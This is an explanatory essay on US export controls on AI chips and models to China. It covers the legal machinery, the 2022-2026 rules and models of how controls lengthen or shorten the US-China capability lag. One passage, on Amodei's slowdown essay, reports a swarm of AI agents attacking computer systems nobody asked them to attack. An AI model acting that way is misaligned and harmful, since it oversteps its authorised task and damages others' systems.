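# What speeds up AI competition between countries: export controls, informal alliances and know-how carried by scientists

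## How AI capability crosses borders and what export controls restrict

Countries compete in artificial intelligence (AI) chiefly through models, which are computer programs that companies train on very large amounts of data to write, reason, program and carry out tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind them at about ninety per cent. All other countries rely to some degree on supplies from abroad, and so does China, whose leading developers have trained models on American-designed chips.

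Since October 2022, the US government has used that reliance to try to hold Chinese AI back, mainly through export controls, which forbid supplying a good, technology or service to certain foreigners without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs them. People who study the policy disagree about whether it works. Some think a rival without chips falls behind, while others think cutting it off makes it build its own supply sooner. A third group thinks the law matters less than either side assumes, because skilled researchers move between countries and take their knowledge with them.

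### What carries capability between countries

AI capability crosses borders through chips (and the machines that make them), models, written research and people. Governments control chips fairly tightly but have almost no control over published papers.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and specialised chips supply most of it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons why governments try to control compute first. A large training run needs so much hardware and electricity that outsiders can detect it. Sellers can refuse to supply chips to a buyer. Officials can also count a run's arithmetic operations and put a number in a regulation, which they cannot do with an idea. The machines that make the chips are even scarcer, because only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography equipment that prints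 the finest circuits. But Ansari notes that after chips are sold, the controls do not by themselves let Washington see who is using them, catch a resale through a third country, or stop a barred company from renting equivalent chips in someone else's data centre.

Models cross borders in two forms. One is the closed model, whose developer keeps the weights (the billions of numbers the model has learned) and sells use of the model as a service. The developer can therefore cut a customer off, and a government can press it to do so. In June 2026 Anthropic, an American developer, withdrew its two most advanced models worldwide at short notice after a US order required export licences for them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists ways to get around a refusal, including stealing the weights, buying access through an intermediary, and distillation, which means training one model on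 the outputs of another so that it acquires some of its abilities. The paper's mathematical model assumes that each excluded group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline rates, which are assumed rather than measured, are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, giving average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Whatever the exact rates, withholding a model makes defenders wait longer than adversaries whenever the adversaries are better connected.

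An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and adapt it. Nobody can recall the copies once they have been downloaded, but hardware still limits who can run them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 as an open-weight release, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of about twenty H200s, data-centre chips designed by the American company Nvidia, and running the model would require additional memory.

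Weights, papers, code and designs are codified knowledge, which people can send to one another. American export law leaves published knowledge of this kind almost entirely unrestricted. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, a section of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), unclassified technology and software fall outside the controls once the public can get them without restriction, for instance on an open website or at an open conference. Even an unpublished manuscript may go to a foreign co-author if the writer intends to publish it. The exceptions concern encryption software and files for making firearms. A laboratory that keeps its training methods secret does more to stop them from spreading than the regulations do.

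People also carry tacit knowledge across borders. This is skill that is hard to write down and that newcomers usually learn by working beside someone who has it, such as judging whether a training run that has started to go wrong will recover. A state can refuse visas and require a licence before foreigners see certain technology at work, but it cannot take back what a researcher has already learned.

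### How a US export control works

The legal basis for US export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the act provides for a list of controlled items and licences to export them, and allows BIS to change the rules without first asking for public comment. A new chip rule can therefore already be in force when companies first learn of it.

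An exporter first checks the US Commerce Control List, where entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mostly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The October 2023 rule set the main threshold at 4,800. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800.

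Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use, and BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect to get the licence. Under case-by-case review, neither outcome is presumed. A presumption of denial is effectively a ban, and until January 2026 it was the standing policy for advanced chips bound for China, which belongs to "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the licence requirement also applies to chips sent anywhere else outside the United States if the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in one of these countries. A Chinese firm that builds a data centre in Malaysia therefore needs the licence there too.

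The law also covers goods that never enter the United States. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* apply the EAR to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it was made by a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American tools, so a Taiwanese manufacturer may need the US government's permission to supply chips to a Chinese customer.

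Knowledge can count as an export without leaving the country. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, and BIS treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Letting the person look at equipment can count as a release under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15 Release*, and so can a conversation. University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* tells the university's staff that the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information, which is close to a theory of tacit knowledge. The rule has a wide gap, however, because BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts permanent residents along with citizens and people with protected status. An engineer on a work visa may need a licence to see a process,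 but would not need one after getting a green card.

The definition of a release was broader in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), which included the use abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States". BIS rewrote the definition in 2016, and the current one has no such clause. A researcher who returns home and explains controlled technology to new colleagues still releases it, but the rule is much harder to apply to someone who is simply better at their work after five years in California.

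BIS can impose a licence requirement without issuing a public rule, by sending an is-informed letter to a single named company. Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) describes such letters as a way of putting individual companies on notice. Outsiders may learn of a letter only when the company tells its shareholders.

### The chip rules from October 2022 to January 2026

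The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by a critic of the controls, traces them to a belief in Washington that compute is a choke point at which the United States could slow China down. The main steps were these:

- October 2022: BIS required licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making such chips. It also restricted what Americans could do to support advanced chip factories there. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, came under pressure to follow.
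- October 2023: BIS changed the performance thresholds, which caught chips that Nvidia had modified for Chinese customers. It also extended the licence requirement to other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*, explains the worry behind this: Chinese institutions might be renting chips abroad or buying them through shell companies.
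- December 2024: BIS added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and wrote new foreign-direct product rules. It also put many more Chinese firms on the Entity List, its register of companies that exporters may not supply without a licence.
- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a licensing system for the whole world. It announced the framework's withdrawal in May.
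- April 2025: BIS imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to stay within the earlier limits, and on AMD's comparable MI308. It seems to have done so by is-informed letters, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*.
- July 2025: The government reversed course on the H20, and Nvidia announced that it expected to receive licences.
- January 2026: BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau.

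The H20 episode shows how little warning a company may get. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported that, according to Nvidia, officials had said the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and later that the export requirement would last "for the indefinite future". The requirement lasted three months.

The H200 rule followed an announcement by President Trump on 8 December 2025. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Under the rule, a Chinese company's application for H200s in Shanghai gets case-by-case review,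 while an application for the same company's data centre in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The January 2025 framework was the broadest of these measures, but companies never had to comply with most of it. It sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, kept essentially unrestricted access to American chips. Adversaries such as China stayed blocked. Most countries, including India and almost two dozen NATO members, fell in between. Winter-Levy puts the limit for each of these countries at roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government could double its limit by reaching an agreement with Washington.

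For each middle-tier country, BIS would presumptively approve applications until the country had used up its allocation, then refuse them. Companies that accepted security conditions could avoid this limit. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes a single authorisation that let a trusted firm build data centres in most of the world, provided it kept at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American firms also had to keep half of theirs in the United States.

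The framework would also have introduced the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. They applied to closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, ten times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. According to Winter-Levy, no model that existed in January 2025 met the 10^26 threshold. BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, so each strong open release, from any country, would have shrunk the set of controlled models.

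Nvidia and Oracle strongly opposed the framework, arguing that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. This effect is known as backfill, in which a second supplier sells what the first has withheld. Biden administration officials answered that China could not yet meet its own demand for AI chips, let alone export them in quantity. The Trump administration sided with the companies. The department said in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), published two days before the compliance date of 15 May, that the framework would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for the next eighteen months, while lawyers argued over which older requirements had survived inside it. BIS formally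 removed most of it, including the entry for model weights, in a November 2026 rule on data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Three meanings of "speeding up AI"

An accelerant is a factor that makes a country reach a given AI capability earlier than it otherwise would have. The definition names a country because people who complain that a policy "speeds up AI" may mean that the leader advances sooner, that a follower catches up sooner, or that more countries compete. A policy can have one of these effects without the others.

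The capability lag is F − L, where L is the date the leading country first has a model at a given level of ability and F is the date the follower does. A policy that brings L forward by three months and leaves F unchanged lengthens the lag by three months, even though the world gets the capability earlier. The lag shortens if the follower speeds up or the leader is delayed, so a shrinking lag is weak evidence that the follower has sped up. If a Gulf state buys enough chips to train its first capable model, the number of competitors rises, but L and F may not change. In each case, measuring the policy's effect requires knowing when the country would have reached that level without it, which nobody can observe.

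Licensed sales of H200 chips to China let a Chinese developer train its next model sooner. But the factories that make the chips also serve American buyers, who may wait longer for their own orders when the factories are full. Because of this risk, BIS made every applicant certify that its exports will not delay an American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. If those certifications prove unreliable, the sales would help China catch up by speeding up its developers and slowing down American ones. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, expected the United States to gain instead. He said in the BIS announcement that selling the H200 under these conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

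## The case that export controls slow rivals down

People who think the controls work argue that AI capability depends mostly on compute, and that compute is the one input the United States can keep from China. The best-known of them is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that in some respects came close to the best American ones and seemed to have cost much less to train. Its release raised doubts about whether the controls had achieved anything. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's progress made the controls "even more existentially important". Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, sets out the argument at greater length. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, made a similar case to a Senate committee a month later in *AI and the American Dream* (2026).

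Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it stands to gain from tight controls. Chris McGuire, who studies chips at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), doesn't sell models and also wants the controls to stay. When President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, McGuire told a CFR briefing that this was "a sea change in U.S. technology policy".

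### Why a shortage of chips might last

The argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better at a wide range of tasks as developers train them with more compute. In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Talent, data and energy matter too, but China has plenty of all three and Washington can do little about that. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, therefore called chips and the tools that make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

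The few companies that make the most advanced chips and chipmaking tools are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. To replace this supply chain, China would need its own lithography equipment, its own high-bandwidth memory and factories that can make both the memory and the processors in large numbers. Citing McGuire's work, Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, the main Chinese supplier. He thinks the controls on chipmaking tools may matter more than those on chips, because a tool lets China keep making chips for years, while a chip only provides compute. His main example of success is extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which the United States has worked with the Dutch government to keep out of China since 2019.

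Amodei argues that export controls still matter despite DeepSeek's low costs, which seem to show that a clever developer can manage with fewer chips. He says better methods rarely lead anyone to use less compute. If a new technique makes training twice as efficient, a developer could build the same model for half the money, but a better model is worth so much that the developer spends the full budget anyway. American companies can also adopt the technique. If one side has four times as many chips as the other and both double their efficiency, the first still has four times the effective compute.

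Anthropic calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also use chips, so the side with more chips should find more improvements. That advantage should grow as models do more of the research.

### From a shortage to a lag

A simple formula turns a compute shortfall into time. Suppose the leader's effective compute, meaning its processing power multiplied by the efficiency with which it uses that power, grows by a factor of g every year. The follower's grows at the same rate but is always smaller by a factor of k. After L more years of growth the follower has multiplied its compute by g^L, so it reaches the leader's present level when g^L = k. Taking logarithms gives:

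L = ln k / ln g

With a fourfold shortfall and fourfold yearly growth, L = ln 4 / ln 4, or one year. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it assumes that capability depends only on effective compute and that k stays constant.

The result depends heavily on g. Amodei cites a 2020 estimate, from a team he led, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.68 a year. In January 2025 he guessed that the total efficiency gain had reached a factor of about 4 a year. Neither number includes growth in spending. If developers also doubled their spending on compute every year, the 4 would become 8, and g would be 8. For k, Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls.

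| Compute shortfall | g = 1.68 | g = 4 | g = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 32 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| k = 11 | 55 months | 21 months | 14 months |

If g is 4 or 8, the elevenfold shortfall produces a lag that falls within the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic thinks the United States could secure by tightening the controls and stopping distillation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, which implies a g between about 3 and 10.

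DeepSeek provides a rough check. Amodei guessed that the company had a third to a half as many chips as the major American developers, which at g = 4 implies a lag of six to nine and a half months. He separately judged its V3 model to be close to American models seven to ten months older. The two ranges roughly agree, but this is weak evidence because both rest on estimates by Amodei, who has a stake in the issue.

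Because the formula is logarithmic, each doubling of the shortfall adds the same amount of time to the lag, six months at g = 4. Increasing the shortfall from fourfold to eightfold therefore adds as much time as increasing it from eightfold to sixteenfold, and it may be much easier to enforce. Faster progress also shortens the lag. This is a problem for supporters of the controls, because Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The difference in capability on any given day need not shrink, because k is unchanged, so a military advantage might survive. But safety research takes months, and the same chip advantage would leave less time for it.

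If Anthropic is right that compute leads to better algorithms, the follower's lag would grow. For example, if the leader's effective compute grew fourfold a year and the follower's threefold, a follower that started with a quarter of the leader's effective compute would be about 15 months behind at first and about 21 months behind two years later. Critics of the controls expect them to make the follower grow faster instead.

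New training methods can also make having more chips less of an advantage for a while. R1 was one of the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) to work through a problem before answering. Developers were then spending so little on this stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains, and a company with few chips could afford that. Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point" and expected companies with more chips to pull away as spending on the new method rose.

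### What supporters want the lead for

Part of the case for export controls is military. Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI. Anthropic points to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone in the United States had an equivalent for defence.

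Supporters also say that a country with a lead can be more cautious. Anthropic argues that when two countries are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. According to Finviz, Amodei told the news site Axios that cutting off China's chip supply "gives us the time and the buffer to deal with these dangers properly".

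By autumn 2026 this had become an argument for slowing down. In the September essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies limit how fast they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that even an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

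In the essay that proposed an AI slowdown, Amodei still asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He predicted that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to a Russian state outlet's version of a critical Chinese report, *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (Sputnik, 2026). In November, he again called for talks with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

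The slowdown depends on the controls. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the September essay as saying that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because beyond that point Chinese developers would overtake them. Using the lead for safety work also reduces the military advantage. If American companies had a 21-month lead and used 18 months of it on safety work, they would have three months of military advantage left. If they used none of it on safety work, the controls would have delayed China without making anyone more careful. A Chinese lag also wouldn't stop American companies from racing each other. Amodei accepts that they would have to coordinate, and that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

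If China also slowed down, the United States would not use up its lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will never sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual agreement. Chip controls could therefore also serve as leverage, but only if Washington would relent once China agreed, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the controls in place whatever happens.

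An American lead could also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American advantage could give Beijing a reason to move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects before the advantage became permanent.

The value of a lag of a year or two depends on what happens during it. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects to the assumption that a short period will decide the competition, and notes that the predicted period keeps moving. In January 2025, Amodei expected the decisive AI systems in 2026–27. Anthropic's paper moved them to 2028, and the September essay referred to the next three to five years. If no irreversible advantage appears in that time, the lag only means that China gets each capability somewhat later. The acceleration Amodei describes makes a decisive period more plausible than it was in early 2025, though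 it does not show when that period would end.

### What the view must show

Export controls cause a lag only if they are the reason Chinese developers are short of chips, little compute gets around the controls, and China is slow to build its own supply.

The evidence that a chip shortage is holding Chinese companies back comes largely from the companies themselves. Feith says that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that supplying the restricted chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. These statements show that the companies want more chips, but not why they have so few. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, are short of compute because of both the controls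 and a lack of capital, and Anthropic agrees that they lack the revenue to match American spending.

To estimate the controls' effect, the formula should include only the part of the shortfall that they cause. Suppose China would have had a third of America's compute without controls, because its companies have less money, and has an eleventh with them. At g = 4, the controls would account for ln (11/3) / ln 4, or about 11 months of the 21-month lag. The one-third figure is invented, but any honest estimate needs some figure for China's share without controls.

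Supporters of export controls have had to revise their view of smuggling. In 2025 Amodei thought that China might get tens of thousands of chips past the controls but that a million would be physically difficult to smuggle. Feith cites a later estimate that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (the H100 is the Nvidia chip that preceded the H200). The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's compute. Smuggling on this scale weakens the policy less than that share suggests, because the lag grows with the logarithm of the compute shortfall. Without the smuggled chips, the shortfall would be 1.5 times as large, which at g = 4 would add only three and a half months to the lag.

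Smuggling is only one of the leaks. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have also stayed close to the frontier by renting restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres and by distilling American models. Distillation is a particular problem for the formula, since a developer that copies abilities from a better model needs less compute to reach them. Leaks may well explain why Chinese developers have stayed close, but this explanation makes it hard to refute the view that controls slow rivals down, because its supporters can credit the controls if Chinese models are far behind and blame leaks if they are close. Only independent measurements of the leaks could show whether the controls are useful despite them or make little difference.

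Export controls need to delay Chinese substitutes only for as long as the lead matters. If the decisive period ends around 2030, the controls could succeed even if China built a complete chip industry a few years later. In April 2025 the chief executive of ASML said that China would need "many, many years" to develop extreme-ultraviolet machines. That December, according to Brussels Report, Reuters found that scientists in Shenzhen had already built a prototype. He may still be right, because a prototype has to be developed into a machine that prints good chips reliably and in large numbers, but his estimate now looks less certain.

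China can still expand its factories with foreign equipment. Feith complains that it buys enormous volumes from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and from American companies that ship from offshore sites. He supports the MATCH Act, a bill under which the United States would press Japan and the Netherlands to adopt its restrictions, and would apply the foreign direct product rules if they refused.

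## The case that export controls speed rivals up

Critics of the controls think China is buying so much chipmaking equipment partly because Washington has taught Chinese companies not to rely on American chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. They suspect the restrictions are "precisely what accelerated the erosion" of the American lead, because they forced China to build a cheaper, open and self-sufficient set of technologies. According to the Cairo Review, even Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, now more or less accepts that the controls have sped China up.

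Chinese developers might have caught up even faster if they had been able to buy all the chips they wanted, so critics of export controls need to explain how refusing to sell chips could make the buyer stronger.

The best-known advocate of this view is Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. In May 2025 he called the export control "a failure" (Axios, 2025). In the same remarks, he said it had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support to accelerate their development", according to Quartz.

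Nvidia would profit if Washington accepted this argument. Huang has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, and ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) states that he and his company have a financial incentive. A critic quoted in Brown's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* thought Huang was the wrong person to ask for "objective advice" on the matter. At a hearing in December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of putting national security at risk to raise Nvidia's profits (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

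But people who sell no chips make the same argument, including Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project. Huang is also not asking for unrestricted trade. In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the same hearing, he said America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, and that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology.

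When Nvidia sells chips to China, a model developer such as Alibaba gains compute now, but a chipmaker such as Huawei loses an order. Blocking the sale has the opposite effects. Most critics can therefore accept that the controls set Chinese developers back at first, as long as a stronger Chinese chip industry later makes up for it.

### A guaranteed market

An export ban removes a better product from the Chinese market, so Chinese suppliers can sell chips that few customers would otherwise have chosen. Huang estimated that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips before the controls. He put its share at 50 per cent in May 2025 and, according to Ma's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025), at zero by that October. In December 2026 he warned Congress that restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to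 build up its scale, technologies and standards (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Huang is an interested party, and his figures measure Nvidia's lost market share, not how much Chinese chipmakers learned.

The guaranteed market is more valuable because software is hard to move between chips. Most AI programs use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns U.S. AI hardware export rules could backfire* says that moving programs from one to the other takes several months and hundreds of developers. Companies have little reason to pay for that while they can buy Nvidia chips, and once they have paid for it, they have less reason to return to Nvidia.

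Sales also let a manufacturer learn by doing. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time total output doubled. Chip factories learn similarly, by finding out why some chips on a wafer fail. If a chipmaker's costs fell at the rate Wright found, making eight times as many chips (three doublings) would roughly halve the cost of each. Revenue from imperfect early products also pays for the next attempt.

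This works only if the supplier can make more chips. If its factories are full, extra demand raises prices and waiting times. Controls on chipmaking equipment may therefore offset the help that chip controls give the supplier, and someone could accept Huang's argument about chips and still want to withhold the machines that make them.

Washington no longer decides alone whether the Chinese market is closed to American chips. Beijing was already steering buyers towards domestic chips by the time President Trump agreed to H200 sales, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story. Nvidia said that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell all the H200s its licences covered, and its H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. In November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the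 H200 to China. Lifting the American controls now might therefore do little to expose Huawei to competition. Critics can argue that the controls had turned Beijing against American chips before Washington relaxed them, though supporters can answer that Beijing would have closed the market anyway as soon as its own chips were good enough.

### What scarcity does to research

Economists have a theory of how a shortage changes what people invent. In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), Daron Acemoglu modelled companies that choose which technologies to improve according to what pays best. Suppose the economy uses two inputs, imported chips and domestic chips, and imports become scarce. Two forces then pull research in opposite directions:

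- The price effect: what the scarce input produces becomes more expensive, so it pays to find ways of getting more out of each imported chip.
- The market-size effect: an invention earns more when people can use it with more equipment, so it pays to improve technology for the domestic chips that buyers now have.

Which effect wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers replace one input with the other when their relative price changes. Let x be the new ratio of imported to domestic chips divided by the old one. With technology unchanged, the reward for improving imported-chip technology, relative to domestic-chip technology, changes by

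x^(−1/σ) × x = x^(1 − 1/σ)

where the first factor on the left is the price effect and the second is the market-size effect.

If a control cuts the ratio to a quarter, x is 1/4. If the chips are good substitutes (say, σ = 2), the price effect is 2 and the market-size effect is 1/4, so their product is 1/2. Improving domestic chips becomes twice as attractive as before, relative to improving the use of imported ones. If the chips are poor substitutes (σ = 0.5), the price effect is 16 and the product is 4, so research goes into getting more out of the few imported chips. At σ = 1, the two effects cancel.

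Moving from CUDA to CANN takes a lot of work, which suggests that σ is low at first and rises as companies rewrite their software. The theory would then predict that Chinese companies first find ingenious ways to use scarce Nvidia chips, then shift towards Huawei. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes something like the first stage. It attributes DeepSeek's cheap models to better memory management and the use of synthetic data (training material generated by other models), and calls such work a rational response to the controls. It also accepts that the controls seem to limit Chinese companies' compute. American developers can copy the techniques DeepSeek publishes, so the scarcity that prompted them may bring forward the next American model as well as the next Chinese one.

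Acemoglu's theory is about the direction of research, though critics sometimes apply it to the amount. A shortage can redirect a country's effort and still leave it worse off, because engineers who spend six months rewriting software for Huawei's chips aren't improving models during that time. For the controls to speed China up overall, someone has to add effort, and the obvious candidate is the Chinese state.

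### State money and the plans that came before the controls

A government might pay extra for worse chips so that its country can have a chip industry in ten years, but a private company usually won't. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reported Huang's remark that Beijing was subsidising energy to get local companies to run Chinese chips. Such a subsidy can make the worse chip the cheaper one to use. Mueller's *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* points to a larger measure, Big Fund III, a $47 billion Chinese state fund for semiconductors launched in May 2024.

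The main objection to the whole view is that China was already building up its own capacity before the controls of October 2022. The fund is the third of its kind, and the first dates from 2014. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, traces American worry about Chinese AI to Beijing's decision in 2015 to make AI a top national priority. In 2017 China adopted a plan to build up its own AI capacity through subsidies, research spending, venture funds and forced technology transfer. If China would have spent the $47 billion anyway, the controls aren't responsible for what the money achieves, only for any effort they added.

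It is hard to work out how much the controls added, because they had no clear starting date. A witness from FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants the controls kept, told a House committee that President Trump introduced groundbreaking export controls in his first term. Some Chinese spending between 2017 and 2022 may therefore have been a reaction to earlier American restrictions, but the 2015 priority can't have been, because it was set before Trump took office.

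Mueller's argument withstands this reply better than Huang's does. He agrees that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency all along, and calls the fund the latest step towards it. But Beijing lacked the cooperation of China's commercial companies, which were happy to buy American. He argues that Washington, by cutting those companies off, gave them the same interest as the planners. If he is right, the added effort is mostly private, and a tally of government budgets would miss it. It would show up in engineers' time and in orders that companies placed with Huawei before any official told them to.

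### Why customers elsewhere look for other suppliers

The controls also affect countries that Washington isn't trying to hold back. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained why in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks for payments, data and manufacturing tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can exploit it by watching what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or by shutting others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. The American chip controls are an example of the chokepoint effect.

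When a country uses a chokepoint, every other user sees that the same could happen to them, and those with enough at stake start looking for alternatives. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing access to American AI would cost a country's banks $100 million, and keeping a second supplier ready costs $5 million a year. The second supplier is worth having once the yearly chance of a cut-off passes 5 per cent. A single refusal can therefore change behaviour in countries it didn't directly affect, because it raises their estimate of that chance even though a cut-off would cost them no more than before.

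Unpredictable policy raises that estimate too. Chatham House complains that the Trump administration relaxed the rules on some chips while Congress tried to tighten them. It concludes that American allies and middle powers must be careful about depending on AI they don't control. It sees the growth of sovereign AI as a result of this. Sovereign AI is a country's effort to control the models, computing power and data it depends on. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates now build on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models.

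People may also choose Qwen because it is free and good, not because they fear Washington. Hedging, like Chinese self-sufficiency, started before the chip controls. Aaronson dates the European Union's wish to avoid dependence on other countries to the years after the 2008 financial crisis. It is also unclear how much foreign hedging speeds up China. Chinese chipmakers earn little from backfill while they have few chips to spare, and a developer that gives its model away earns little directly from each new user. Hedging is more likely to lead more countries to try to build their own AI.

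### When the rival comes out ahead

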